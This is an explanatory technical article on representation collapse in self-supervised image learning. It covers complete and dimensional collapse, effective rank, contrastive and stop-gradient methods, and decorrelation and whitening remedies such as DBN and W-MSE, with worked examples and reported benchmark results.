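# Representation collapse in self-supervised learning under a strong redundancy penalty

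## How self-supervised training works and what collapse means

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes it as inventing a target for each image, then applying ordinary supervised learning to those targets. The targets matter mainly because training on them teaches the network features (numbers computed from an input) that later tasks can use. This helps most where labels are expensive, as in medicine, an example from *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023).

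A common self-supervised method for images alters each photograph at random in two ways and trains the network to give both altered copies the same features. The network can also meet this goal by giving every photograph the same features, which makes them useless. Researchers call this collapse. One defence is a redundancy penalty, an extra term in training that keeps the features from repeating one another. It works well at a moderate strength, but when it is too strong, accuracy drops, sometimes to the level of guessing. Papers often call this collapse too, although something quite different may have happened to the features.

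### The training setup

The layout that Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) used in *Barlow Twins* is typical of the methods that matter here. It runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of images (2,048 at a time) and make two views of each. A view is one randomly altered copy. The program always crops the image and resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. It may also flip the crop, shift its colours, turn it grey, blur it or invert its bright tones.
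2. Pass each view through the encoder, the network that people keep after training. In Barlow Twins this is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, without its final classification layer. It outputs 2,048 numbers per view, the representation.
3. Pass the representation through the projector, a stack of three layers that exists only for training. It outputs 8,192 numbers, the embedding.
4. Compute a loss (the number that training tries to lower) from the embeddings of the whole batch, and adjust the weights of both networks. The part of the loss that makes the two embeddings of one image agree is the invariance term.
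5. After training, throw the projector away and test the encoder with a linear probe: freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations using labels, and count how often the classifier is right on new images.

Both views go through networks with the same weights, hence "twins". On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the linear probe on Barlow Twins reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the same kind of encoder trained with labels.

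It may seem odd to apply the loss to one output and test another. The reason is empirical. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the paper that introduced the SimCLR method, found that the layer before the projector beat the layer after it by more than 10 percentage points in the linear probe. Its conjecture is that an embedding trained to ignore changes of colour or orientation loses information that a later task might need, while the representation one step earlier still has some of it. So damage to the embedding and damage to the representation are separate facts, and an experiment has to measure both. (The vocabulary doesn't help. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, use "embedding" for the encoder's output and "representation" for the projector's, the reverse of Zbontar and colleagues.)

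### Why agreement is not enough

The simplest invariance term is a squared distance. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, stripped the setup down to this loss:

$$L = \text{average of } \|z - z'\|^2$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of two views of one image, and the average runs over images and random alterations. A squared distance can't be negative, so the loss can't go below zero. If the network outputs the same vector $c$ for every input, then $z = z' = c$, every term is $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$, and the loss is at its minimum.

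Such a network is easy to reach, because setting the last layer's weights to zero leaves only that layer's constant offset. A network that captured the content of each photograph and ignored the cropping perfectly would also score zero, but the invariance term does not favor it, and it is a far harder function to learn. Training does not undo the collapse, because the gradient on each embedding is proportional to $z - z'$, which is zero once all outputs coincide.

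Hua and colleagues saw this happen when they trained with the squared distance alone on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The loss and the spread of the embeddings both went to 0.00. The linear probe still scored 35.44%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the probe's input is the representation, which retains some information about the image even when the encoder is poorly trained. Newer methods that predict one embedding from another can collapse in the same way. As *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes, if every embedding is $c$, a predictor that always outputs $c$ makes no errors.

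Some methods prevent collapse by pushing the embeddings of different images apart. Barlow Twins and a related method, VICReg, instead add a redundancy penalty on the correlation or covariance between features. The redundancy weight multiplies this penalty to set how much it counts relative to the invariance term.

The idea behind the penalty comes from neuroscience. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the senses receive highly redundant signals, and that sensory processing recodes them into a factorial code, one whose components are statistically independent. Forty years later, his *Redundancy reduction revisited* argued that the original hypothesis put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons, but was right to draw attention to redundancy. The penalties in Barlow Twins and VICReg target only correlation, which is less than the independence in Barlow's principle, because two features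 can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. This is true of $x$ and $x^2$ when $x$ is spread evenly around zero.

### Variance, correlation and effective rank

Suppose a network gives four images three features each.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Every feature averages zero. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its own average, so the three variances are 1, 4 and 1. The covariance of two features is the average product of their distances from their averages. For features 1 and 2, all four products are 2, so the covariance is 2. For features 1 and 3, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the covariance is 0. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). For features 1 and 2 it is 2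 / (1 × 2) = 1, the highest value possible. Shrinking both features tenfold reduces their covariance a hundredfold but leaves their correlation at 1. This difference matters a good deal for VICReg, which penalises covariance.

The covariance matrix collects all these numbers, with variances on the diagonal:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances of the data along a new set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that positions along them are uncorrelated. Here they are 5, 1 and 0, which add up to 6, the same total variance as before. The third is zero because feature 2 is always twice feature 1, so the points lie on a plane and the network's three features use only two dimensions.

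Counting the non-zero eigenvalues is too brittle for real data, where a trace of noise turns 0 into 0.000001 and the count goes back up to three. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smooth count instead. Write the embeddings as a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature, and take its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ (if every feature averages zero, these are the square roots of the eigenvalues above times the number of images). Divide each by their sum, take the entropy, and exponentiate:

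$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the directions, and the exponential converts that into a number of dimensions. For the even spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1), each $p_k$ is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and the effective rank is 4. For the spectrum (97, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

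Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant leaves it unchanged. The effective rank therefore cannot be used to detect when every feature shrinks by the same factor, and it is undefined for a matrix of zeros.

Papers also differ in which values they use in the effective rank formula. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use the singular values of the embedding matrix, while *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses eigenvalues. For the three-feature table, singular values give 1.86 and eigenvalues give 1.57, so effective ranks from two papers may not be comparable.

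Effective rank is widely used. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it and the linear probe as the field's two standard health checks, and *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses it as a primary diagnostic for collapse. This wide use doesn't establish how well effective rank predicts accuracy, and Garrido and colleagues recommend it only for comparing runs of one method.

### Three different failures

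In the baseline example, a network that has not collapsed has two features and gives images A to D the embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with both views of each image getting the same embedding. Each feature has variance 1, the two features are uncorrelated, and the effective rank is 2, the maximum.

In complete collapse, all inputs receive nearly the same embedding.

| Image | View 1 | View 2 |
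|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| B | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| C | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| D | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |

When every input gets the same embedding, variance is zero and the views agree perfectly. Variance is a safer measure of this failure than effective rank, which is undefined once the average embedding is subtracted, as it is in the covariance matrix. In a real run, a little variation remains, and the effective rank then describes its shape but not its size. For example, dividing the healthy embeddings by 1,000 and adding (0.5, 0.2) to each still gives an effective rank of 2 after the average is subtracted. Without the subtraction, the shared vector dominates and the effective rank is close to 1.

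In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) define dimensional collapse as the case where embeddings still vary, but only within a subspace of fewer dimensions than are available.

| Image | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| D | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

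Each feature has a healthy variance of 1.25 and the views agree, but the second feature repeats the first, so their correlation is 1 and the effective rank is 1 instead of 2. Hua and colleagues make the same distinction, associating vanishing variance with complete collapse and strong correlation with dimensional collapse. Unlike the toy table, real cases vary in degree, since an embedding with 8,192 features might fill 5,000 dimensions or 50. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) treats complete collapse as the extreme case in which the rank reaches zero. Some dimensional collapse may be harmless. *iQRL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that a lower-dimensional description of the input is often the goal of representation learning.

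Loss of invariance looks like this:

| Image | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Within each view, the features have variance 1 and zero correlation, and the effective rank is 2 out of 2, just as in the healthy network. But feature 1 in the first view has zero correlation with feature 1 in the second, and the same is true of feature 2 (image A matches by chance). Such features might record the tint or crop that the program happened to apply, and they carry little stable information about the photograph.

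A redundancy penalty with nothing to balance it does not prevent a network from reaching this state. When Zbontar and colleagues trained with only the redundancy penalty, the linear probe scored 0.1% on ImageNet, which is chance for 1,000 classes. That score is consistent with loss of invariance but does not establish it. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, warn that chance accuracy is not enough to diagnose collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can also score at chance. Distinguishing these failures requires measuring the variance, the effective rank and the agreement between views, but many papers report only the accuracy.

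### What papers mean by "model collapse"

"Model collapse" can refer to any of the three. *Enhanced Masked Image Modeling to Avoid Model Collapse on Multi-modal MRI Datasets* (2024) uses it for both complete and dimensional collapse. Zollikofer and colleagues first define it as all embeddings converging to the same point. They later apply it to the drop in accuracy under a large redundancy weight, where convergence to a single point is only one possible outcome.

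"Collapse" also refers to an unrelated problem, in which generative models, such as those that produce text or images, get worse because their training data come from earlier models. The term is used loosely there too. Schaeffer and colleagues found at least eight definitions in *Position* (2025), some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) has a list based on theirs, with definitions ranging from error that grows without bound over successive generations of models to the disappearance of rare cases. These definitions don't apply to the two-view setup, which can collapse on its first run even when trained only on real photographs.

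## Collapse in methods that have no redundancy penalty

Several successful methods have no redundancy penalty. Contrastive methods push the embeddings of different images apart. SimSiam and similar methods treat the two views of an image differently during training, without pushing different images apart. Most of the experiments on collapse in these methods date from 2020 to 2024, and later theoretical work has corrected some of the original explanations for their results.

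### Contrastive learning still loses dimensions

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which Jing and colleagues wrote in 2021 as

$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-\|z_i - z_j\|^2/2} + e^{-\|z_i - z_i'\|^2/2}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of two views of image $i$, and each $z_j$ is the embedding of another image in the batch, called a negative example. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero, when the two views lie close together and the negatives lie far away. Complete collapse gives a high loss because, if all embeddings coincide, every exponential equals 1 and the fraction is $1/N$ for a batch of $N$ images. Each image then adds $\ln N$ to the loss, about 8.3 for the batches of 4,096 that Jing and colleagues used.

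However, the loss depends only on distances, and points can be far apart even if they all lie in a subspace. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive method, on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-feature embeddings on the validation images. Some of the matrix's singular values had dropped to zero, which showed that the negatives had prevented complete collapse but not dimensional collapse.

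### Strong augmentation in one linear layer

Jing and colleagues' first explanation is that the random alterations can be too strong. They modelled the network as a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, and the alterations as random noise added to the input. InfoNCE pulls and pushes through squared distances, and for any difference $d$ between two inputs, the gradient of $\|Wd\|^2/2$ with respect to $W$ is $W d d^\top$. Adding up these gradients shows how the weights change under very small training steps:

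$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1 - \alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^\top$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$'s denominator that comes from image $j$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the share that comes from image $i$'s own second view. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how images differ from one another and makes $W$ grow, while $\hat\Sigma_1$ measures how two views of one image differ and makes $W$ shrink.

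If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)e^{Xt}$. Suppose the data matrix contributes 1 along some direction $u$ and the augmentation matrix contributes 2. Then $X$ has eigenvalue $1 - 2 = -1$ along $u$, and $W(t)u = e^{-t}\,W(0)u$. By $t = 5$ the layer's response to $u$ has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value, and the embedding has effectively lost a dimension.

Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16-by-16 weight matrix. The data had variance 1 in every direction, and they added noise of adjustable variance $k$ to eight of the 16 directions. With strong noise, singular values of the weight matrix vanished. They noted that the result covers only linear networks, and that whether noise counts as "strong" in a nonlinear network depends on more than variance.

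The weak point of this argument is that it holds $X$ fixed. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* found in 2022 that plain InfoNCE does not collapse here, however strong the noise. $X$ depends on the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, which change as $W$ shrinks. When $W$ is close to zero, all embeddings nearly coincide, so the shares are nearly equal. Let $a$ be the data variance along some direction and $c$ the noise variance. Two different images, each with its own noise, differ with variance $2a + 2c$, while two views of one image differ with variance $2c$. The difference, $2a$, is positive, so the weights start to grow again before they reach zero.

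For Gaussian data and noise, the paper's approximation gives a squared singular value of $a / (2(a + c)^2)$ at the end of training. With $a = 1$, that is 0.5 without noise ($c = 0$), 0.125 at $c = 1$ and 0.005 at $c = 9$, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. The noise cancels only if the negatives are noisy too. If they are clean images, strong enough noise can still remove a direction. The description of the 16-by-16 simulation is consistent with clean negatives, which may be why its singular values vanished.

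The same paper found that some changes to this setup can bring collapse back. Giving the matching view less weight in the denominator of InfoNCE, or leaving it out, creates a slight tendency to collapse, proportional to $1/N$. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, adds to this tendency. Rescaling every embedding to length 1, as SimCLR does, can remove directions even when the noise is much weaker than the data. So the spectrum that Jing and colleagues measured is still valid, but strong augmentation alone probably did not cause it.

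Losing a direction can also help. The 2022 paper includes a small regression task in which the label depended on only one of two input features. Adding noise to the irrelevant feature made the network drop it and improved the predictions, while spreading noise equally over both features made the predictions worse.

### Why two layers favour a few directions

Jing and colleagues' second explanation applies even when augmentation is weak and $X$ has only positive eigenvalues. It needs two linear layers, $z = W_2 W_1 x$, whose weights change as follows:

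$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^\top$$

Under these two rules the matrix $W_1 W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ never changes. Both layers keep growing, so this constant difference becomes negligible, and the main output directions of the first layer line up with the main input directions of the second. Each singular value $\sigma_1$ of the first layer then has a partner $\sigma_2$ in the second, and the pair evolves by

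$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = q\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = q\,\sigma_2 \sigma_1^2$$

where $q$ is the strength of $X$ along that direction.

The growth rate of each singular value depends on the square of its partner, so large pairs pull away from small ones. Take $q = 1$, one pair that starts at 1 and another that starts at 0.1. By $t = 0.49$ the first pair has reached 7.07 and the second only 0.1005. What matters for the embedding is the product within each pair, and the ratio between the two products has gone from 100 to almost 5,000. In a single layer both directions would have grown by the same factor and the ratio would not have changed. (The example holds $X$ fixed. In training, $X$ shrinks as the images move apart, which slows the growth.)

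"Low rank" here means a few directions dominate, not that the others are exactly zero. In Jing and colleagues' two-layer simulation, again with 16-by-16 matrices, the smallest few singular values stayed far below the rest. Adding layers produced more collapsed dimensions, with or without a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) between them.

This explanation concerns the path of training, so it doesn't conflict with the 2022 finding that every local minimum of the one-layer loss has the highest possible rank. The learning rate can also affect that path. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) shows that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero when all embeddings lie on one line. In its simulation of 50 points in 50 dimensions, a learning rate of 1 made the repulsion between points overshoot, which sent them onto such a line.

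### DirectCLR

Jing and colleagues used the alignment result to study what a projector does. The 2,048-feature representation underwent dimensional collapse when they trained SimCLR without a projector, but not when they trained it with one. If neighbouring layers align anyway, a linear projector does not have to learn a rotation, because the encoder's last layer can supply it. Only the projector's singular values matter, and the projector drifts towards low rank during training, so it can be made low-rank from the start.

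Their method, DirectCLR, has no trainable projector. It takes a fixed block of the representation's features, rescales it to length 1 and applies InfoNCE to that block alone. This is equivalent to a projector with ones and zeros on its diagonal. They compared it with other projectors after 100 epochs of training on ImageNet.

| Projector used in training | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
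| Orthogonal (a rotation) | 52.2% |
| Trainable diagonal | 60.2% |
| Trainable linear | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (fixed, low-rank and diagonal) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |

A rotation barely improved performance, as expected, and a fixed low-rank projector performed better than a trained one. The features outside the chosen set also learned something, although the loss is not applied to them directly. They can learn because the encoder's last block has a shortcut that copies its input to its output, and that input receives gradients on all its channels. A linear probe on the chosen features alone scored only 47.9%.

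DirectCLR still scored 3.8 points lower than the nonlinear projector, and Jing and colleagues said their theory could not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents dimensional collapse.

### Stop-gradient and the predictor

SimSiam, which Chen and He introduced in 2020, has no negatives and no redundancy penalty. It adds a predictor, a small two-layer network $h$ that takes the embedding of one view and tries to output the embedding of the other. Its loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction and the target:

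$$L = -\cos\big(h(z),\ \text{stopgrad}(z')\big)$$

SimSiam averages this expression over both orderings of the two views. The stop-gradient leaves the value of the loss unchanged, but makes the training program treat $z'$ as a constant. Each update therefore moves the prediction towards the target, not the reverse.

A constant output still gives the lowest possible loss, −1, but training with the stop-gradient did not reach it, and the linear probe scored 67.7% on ImageNet. Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 almost at once and accuracy was at chance (0.1%). Chen and He also measured the spread of the embeddings, which went to zero, so this is clearly complete collapse. Removing the predictor also caused collapse and 0.1% accuracy, because the averaged loss then has the same gradient as a loss without stop-gradient, at half the size. With the predictor frozen at its random starting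 weights, accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and the network had not collapsed.

Training with a stop-gradient can avoid collapse even though collapse minimizes the loss. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver et al., 2025) proves that the updates do not, in general, descend on that loss or on any other smooth function. If they settle, they generally settle somewhere other than collapse. For linear networks, the paper also proves that training always collapses without a stop-gradient or a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which plays a similar role. With either one, the resting points are generally stable, so a network that starts near one stays there. These results do not guarantee that training avoids collapse. Some of the paper's simulations still ended in trivial solutions, and in its video experiments training did not appear to settle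 at all.

The predictor is less essential than the 2020 results suggested. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) uses a rule to choose which side to hold constant. With this rule, SimSiam did not collapse even without a predictor, though accuracy was higher with one.

### The centre vector and the residual

Chen and He suggested that the predictor approximates an average over many random alterations of an image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, tested this by averaging over 10 and then 25 altered copies explicitly. The network still collapsed. They proposed a different account, which starts by splitting each embedding, rescaled to length 1, into two parts:

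$$Z = o + r$$

The centre vector $o$ is the average embedding over the batch, and the residual $r = Z - o$ is the part of an image's embedding that distinguishes it from the rest. Because every embedding $Z$ has length 1, $\|o\|^2$ and the average of $\|r\|^2$ add up to 1, so when one grows, the other shrinks. In complete collapse, the centre vector has length 1 and the residuals are zero.

When a loss contains only agreement between views, it pulls each embedding towards its partner, and that pull includes the centre $o$. All embeddings therefore move partly in the same direction, which lengthens $o$ and strengthens the shared pull at the next step. Preventing this requires a term in the gradient that subtracts $o$.

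Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea by adding one randomly chosen negative per image. The push away from a negative has a centre part, which subtracts the shared vector, and a residual part, which moves away from that particular image. They removed each in turn. Accuracy was 36.21% with both parts and 47.41% with only the centre part. With only the residual part, the network collapsed and scored 1%. The benefit of this negative therefore came from the centre part, and the residual part only added noise.

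They then applied the same split to SimSiam, to the extra gradient that its asymmetry creates.

| Part of the extra gradient kept | Collapse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and residual | No | 66.62% |
| Centre only | No | 48.08% |
| Residual only | No | 66.15% |
| Neither | Yes | 1% |

The residual alone did nearly as well as the full gradient. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to decorrelation. They argue that the predictor learns how the features correlate, and that training it to match the unmodified embedding reduces those correlations. They found that the covariance between features fell during SimSiam training, after the first few epochs. When they shrank the residuals of a partly trained network and then trained it with only a correlation penalty, the residuals recovered quickly. Methods without a redundancy penalty may therefore reduce redundancy anyway. Applying the same split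 to InfoNCE gave a similar result, and removing the residual part raised covariance and greatly reduced accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the role of the centre part separately by replacing the predictor with a single trainable vector added to the embedding. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 49.82%, compared with 66.9% with the usual predictor. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the centre vector.

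A short centre vector rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. If half the images map to $u$ and the other half to $-u$, the centre vector is zero, but the embeddings use only one dimension.

### Barlow Twins without its decorrelation term

Jha, Blaschko and colleagues extended the centre-vector account to several other methods, including Barlow Twins, in *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024). If methods avoid collapse by keeping the centre vector short, Barlow Twins might not need its redundancy penalty, provided that something else removes the centre. They proposed that batch normalisation does this. It subtracts each feature's batch average and divides by the feature's standard deviation, and with large batches the batch average is a good estimate of the dataset average.

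To test this, they trained Barlow Twins on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with only the invariance term and with batch normalisation in place. (Zbontar and colleagues had already tried the invariance term alone on the full ImageNet.) The network did not collapse. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the images with the most similar features, could use the learned features, though less accurately than with the full loss. Measuring the centre vector before and after batch normalisation showed that the normalisation helped to remove it.

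The result is less surprising given that the invariance term in Barlow Twins is $\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2$ rather than a squared distance. Here $C_{ii}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ in one view and the same feature in the other. A constant feature has no variance and so cannot reach a correlation of 1, so complete collapse does not minimise this loss as it would a squared distance. However, thousands of copies of one feature with a correlation of 1 would minimise it. Jha and colleagues reported accuracy and the length of the centre vector but not effective rank, so their test does not show how much dimensional collapse occurred.

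Batch normalisation does not always prevent collapse either. Chen and He's run without stop-gradient collapsed even though it had batch normalisation on the embedding. A likely reason is that their normalisation layer ends with a trainable scale and offset, which can turn standardised features back into a constant, whereas the Barlow Twins loss standardises the features itself. When Chen and He kept the stop-gradient and removed batch normalisation from the projector and predictor, accuracy dropped to 34.6% but the network did not collapse.

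In newer theory, the role of batch normalisation depends on the network's architecture. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) analyses whether a network close to collapse can escape. With a linear projector, the loss surface near collapse has no downward curvature that would lead the network away. A projector with a smooth nonlinearity generally creates this curvature if some gradient remains, which partly answers the question Jing and colleagues left open. ReLU is piecewise linear and does not create it. In CIFAR-10 experiments that started near collapse, networks with a smooth nonlinearity escaped. ReLU networks stayed stuck at a small learning rate without batch normalisation, and the spread of their features changed only with batch normalisation or a larger learning rate.

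Without an explicit penalty, the number of dimensions a representation uses depends on details such as the learning rate, the normalisation layers and the shape of the projector. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank during training, averaged over five runs per method. Methods with neither negatives nor a regulariser stayed at low rank. Contrastive runs began at a higher rank but did not stabilise. An explicit regulariser held the rank steady at a healthy level, except in one configuration, where its gradient was too weak to counteract the squared-distance term and the rank stayed low.

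## Decorrelation and whitening as a remedy for dimensional collapse

If an embedding loses dimensions because its features repeat one another, an obvious remedy is to decorrelate them. Hua and colleagues tested this by starting with only the squared-distance loss and adding one component at a time, which makes the effect of each component fairly clear.

### From a point to a line to a plane

They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a projector that had only two outputs, so that they could plot the embeddings. With the squared distance alone, every embedding landed on one point, and linear-probe accuracy was 28.56%. Next they put batch normalisation on the projector's output. The embeddings then formed a line, because both features varied but one repeated the other, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. Finally they replaced this with decorrelated batch normalisation (DBN), which also removes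 the correlation between features. The embeddings spread over the plane, and accuracy reached 72.45%.

With 128 outputs instead of two, the last step mattered much more.

| Normalisation of the embedding | Average standard deviation | Average correlation strength | Training loss | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
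| DBN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The best features had the highest loss. For 128 features of variance 1, the expected squared distance between two views is $256(1 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between a feature in one view and the same feature in the other. A loss of 7.01 therefore corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.97$, and 39.04 to $\rho \approx 0.85$. Decorrelation reduced agreement between views somewhat, but the features remained largely invariant.

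These runs used batch normalisation without its trainable scale and offset. With the scale and offset, accuracy was at chance (10.00%), as it was in Chen and He's run without stop-gradient.

DBN relies on a form of whitening called ZCA:

$$\hat z = U \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the batch average, the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and $\Lambda$ holds its eigenvalues. Read from right to left, the formula centres the embedding, rotates it onto the uncorrelated directions, divides by the standard deviation along each, and rotates back. The resulting covariance is the identity matrix.

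For wide embeddings, DBN divides the features into groups and whitens each group separately, which leaves correlations between groups. Shuffled-DBN draws the groups at random, so that a feature does not always share a group with the same partners. This lowered the remaining correlation and raised the rank. Hua and colleagues compared the two after 200 epochs, along with their own run of Barlow Twins. (STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet are medium-sized sets derived from ImageNet.)

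| Dataset | DBN | Shuffled-DBN | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.32% | 89.50% | 89.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.49% | 62.95% | 62.84% |
| STL-10 | 82.36% | 86.02% | 85.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.37% | 45.96% | 45.33% |

On the full ImageNet, Shuffled-DBN scored 65.18%, a few points below the best methods in their comparison.

Larger groups decorrelate more thoroughly, so group size roughly controls the strength of decorrelation. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.52% with a group size of 16, 87.69% with 32, 88.75% with 64 and 88.29% with 128. A nearest-neighbour classifier kept improving up to 128, so the small drop in linear-probe accuracy from 64 to 128 is weak evidence that larger groups do harm.

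### W-MSE: whitening with no weight to tune

A redundancy penalty, as in Barlow Twins, is a soft form of whitening because training can leave some correlation in the embeddings in exchange for better agreement. *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues, 2020) removes this trade-off. Its method, W-MSE, whitens the embeddings first and then measures only agreement, so it has no redundancy weight.

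1. Make two or four views of each image, for a batch of 1,024 views in total.
2. Pass them through the encoder and projector to get embeddings of 64 or 128 features.
3. Cut the batch into sub-batches, each with twice as many views as there are features, and never put two views of one image in the same sub-batch. The whitening matrix varies a good deal from batch to batch, and averaging the loss over several sub-batches reduces the effect of this.
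4. In each sub-batch, compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and factor it as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, where $L$ is zero above the diagonal (the Cholesky decomposition). Multiply each centred embedding by $L^{-1}$. The new covariance is $L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top} = I$.
5. Rescale each whitened embedding to length 1 and average the squared distance over all pairs of views of the same image. Four views give six pairs.

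Constant embeddings cannot satisfy the whitening loss, because the whitened output must vary in every direction. When Ermolov and colleagues replaced whitening with batch normalisation, the loss reached zero within 50 epochs, but a linear probe reached only 68.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what Hua's group found.

With four views, W-MSE scored 91.99% on CIFAR-10, 67.64% on CIFAR-100, 91.75% on STL-10 and 49.22% on Tiny ImageNet. All four scores are within two points of those of SimCLR and BYOL, a method related to SimSiam that takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. On ImageNet, W-MSE scored 69.43% after 100 epochs and 72.56% after 400.

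Adding whitening to a contrastive loss, which already prevented complete collapse, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.48% to 77.39%. Training diverged when the whitened features were also rescaled to length 1.

### Full rank is enough

*An Investigation into Whitening Loss for Self-supervised Learning* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that W-MSE constrains embeddings much less than requiring them to be white would. The loss applies to the whitened output, so it is the same however much correlation the whitening step had to remove.

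| Image | Embedding | Whitened output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 0.9) | (1.41, 0) |
| B | (0.9, 1.1) | (0, 1.41) |
| C | (−0.9, −1.1) | (0, −1.41) |
| D | (−1.1, −0.9) | (−1.41, 0) |

The two features have a correlation of 0.98, and the effective rank of the embedding is 1.36. Its covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0.02, so the points form a thin strip along the diagonal. Whitening divides by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ along the strip and by $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$ across it, which turns the strip into a square. If both views of each image get these same embeddings, the loss on the whitened embeddings is zero, so training does not reduce the correlation. A correlation penalty on the embedding before whitening would still give a gradient that reduces it.

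If A and B move to (1, 1), and C and D to (−1, −1), the strip becomes a line, the smaller eigenvalue becomes zero, and whitening would have to divide by zero. No linear transformation can make points on a line fill a plane. The general proof uses the same fact. The whitened output of one view is a full-rank target for the other, and a linear map cannot raise the rank, so only a full-rank embedding can match it. Weng and colleagues also proved that an embedding with any set of positive singular values can reach zero loss under ZCA whitening.

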